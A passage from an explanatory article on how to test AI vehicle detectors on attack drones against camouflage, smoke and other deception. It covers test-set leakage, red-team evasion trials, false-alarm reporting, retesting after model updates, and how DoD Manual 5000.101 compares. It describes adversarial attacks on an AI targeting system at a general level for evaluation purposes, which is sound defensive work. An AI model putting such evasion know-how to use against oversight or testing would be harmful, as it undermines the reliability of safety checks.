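The lowest rate in the table, 20 per cent, would be too pessimistic as a forecast, because supply trucks have to leave the trees to make deliveries and painting them takes work. The enemy's choice of disguise depends on how much time and money each one takes and how much it restricts movement. An army therefore needs a separate rate for each disguise to estimate what will happen when the enemy changes the mix.

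Test pictures can also be too similar to the training pictures. Suppose developers put a random 20 per cent of a video's frames into the test set and train on the rest. A test frame from the middle of the video then has a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training set. At 30 frames a second, those neighbours are almost identical to it, so the model can score well by memorising the truck and road in that video.

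Developers can avoid this by reserving whole flights, places and months for testing. They should also keep some disguises out of the training set, or the test will measure only how well the model handles disguises it was trained on. Even then, a fixed set of pictures doesn't include an opponent who can react. The Dutch comparison of a detector with six human observers is useful for measuring camouflage, but it has the same limitation.

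### What a sound test would report

In a sound test, the drone would fly towards real vehicles with and without each countermeasure, in similar light and against similar backgrounds. The testers would report results separately by distance, sensor and countermeasure. They would also compare any computed pattern with an unoptimised pattern of the same size.

Testing four disguises and one plain vehicle, with 50 approaches each, would take only 250 flights, because each approach covers every distance and a drone with two cameras can record with both at once. With 50 independent approaches, a measured detection rate of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. That is enough to detect a fall to 40 per cent, but a fall to 75 per cent could easily be chance. Fifty approaches to one parked truck on the same afternoon would be much less informative, because the same shadow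 or background might affect them all.

Testers also need to record each stage of guidance separately, noting whether the detector found the vehicle, whether the lock held, and whether the drone would have hit it. For smoke or dazzling, they also need to record how often the drone found the right vehicle again after losing it.

In part of the test, a team of soldiers with a budget and a deadline should try to get vehicles past the drone using any disguise or other method available in the field. The test report should record what they knew about the model, how long they took and what they spent. Without this record, a detector might look robust only because the team had little time and few materials.

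Testers should report false alarms in a unit that is useful to the crew, such as the number of separate objects falsely detected per hour or per kilometre of road. At 30 frames a second, a detector that draws a false box in one of every 1,000 empty frames produces 108 frames with false boxes in an hour, but many of them might show the same shed. Testers should fly over ordinary civilian traffic as well as empty fields, and check calibration in each condition, including among the decoys.

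After each model update, testers can run the saved video through the new model and compare the results within hours. Developers shouldn't have access to these recordings, because they could tune the model to them. Replaying video cannot fully test the guidance, because the camera would have recorded a different picture if the new software had steered differently. Significant changes therefore need new flights.

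### What American test policy requires

The Pentagon's operational test rules for AI already include much of the test described above. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the Department of Defense acquires. It concentrates on supervised learning, or training on labelled examples, which most detectors use. The table compares the manual's procedures with those of the test.

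| Part of the test | What the manual requires |
|---|---|
| Results by distance, sensor and countermeasure | Evidence across the whole range of operating conditions, but no set breakdown |
| Unfamiliar pictures | A separate test set, withheld from developers, with out-of-distribution examples |
| Deliberate deception | Live-fire testing that includes evasion and other attacks on AI |
| Calibration of confidence scores | No specific requirement |
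| False alarms | Precision, the share of detections that are correct, but no rate per hour or kilometre |
| Repetition after updates | A plan for retesting, with criteria that trigger it |

The separate test set is probably the manual's most useful protection. It must share no examples with the data developers use, and the manual lists enlarging it over time as an optional part of testing. The manual also tells testers to consider how compressing a model affects it, and to support a return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly.

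After the Air Force case, it is surprising that the manual does not require a calibration measure. It calls for an evaluation of the "confidence between the user and the DoD system", but that covers whether people trust the system and understand its decisions. A system could score well on trust and still assign 90 per cent confidence to its wrong answers. Testers can add a calibration measure, since the manual allows extra metrics for particular missions.

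The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, also lists continuous and adversarial testing among its methods. But the office responsible for such tests acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the necessary methods and tools are still emerging. This is consistent with DARPA's reason for starting SABER. The Pentagon's operational test office is one of SABER's partners.

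How often models are retested depends on the programme. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 includes both continuous testing and rapid model updates, according to AFACPO's *January 9 Memoranda Set New Direction for Innovation Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but these can conflict. At ten approaches a day, the 250-flight test would take 25 days, so a developer who releases a new model every two weeks would replace the one under test before the test ended. Automated replays could cover the updates in between, and under the manual, testers should automate as much as possible. However, each program manager sets the criteria for further operational testing, and a manager under pressure to deliver could set them so high that most updates are never tested against a new opponent in the field.
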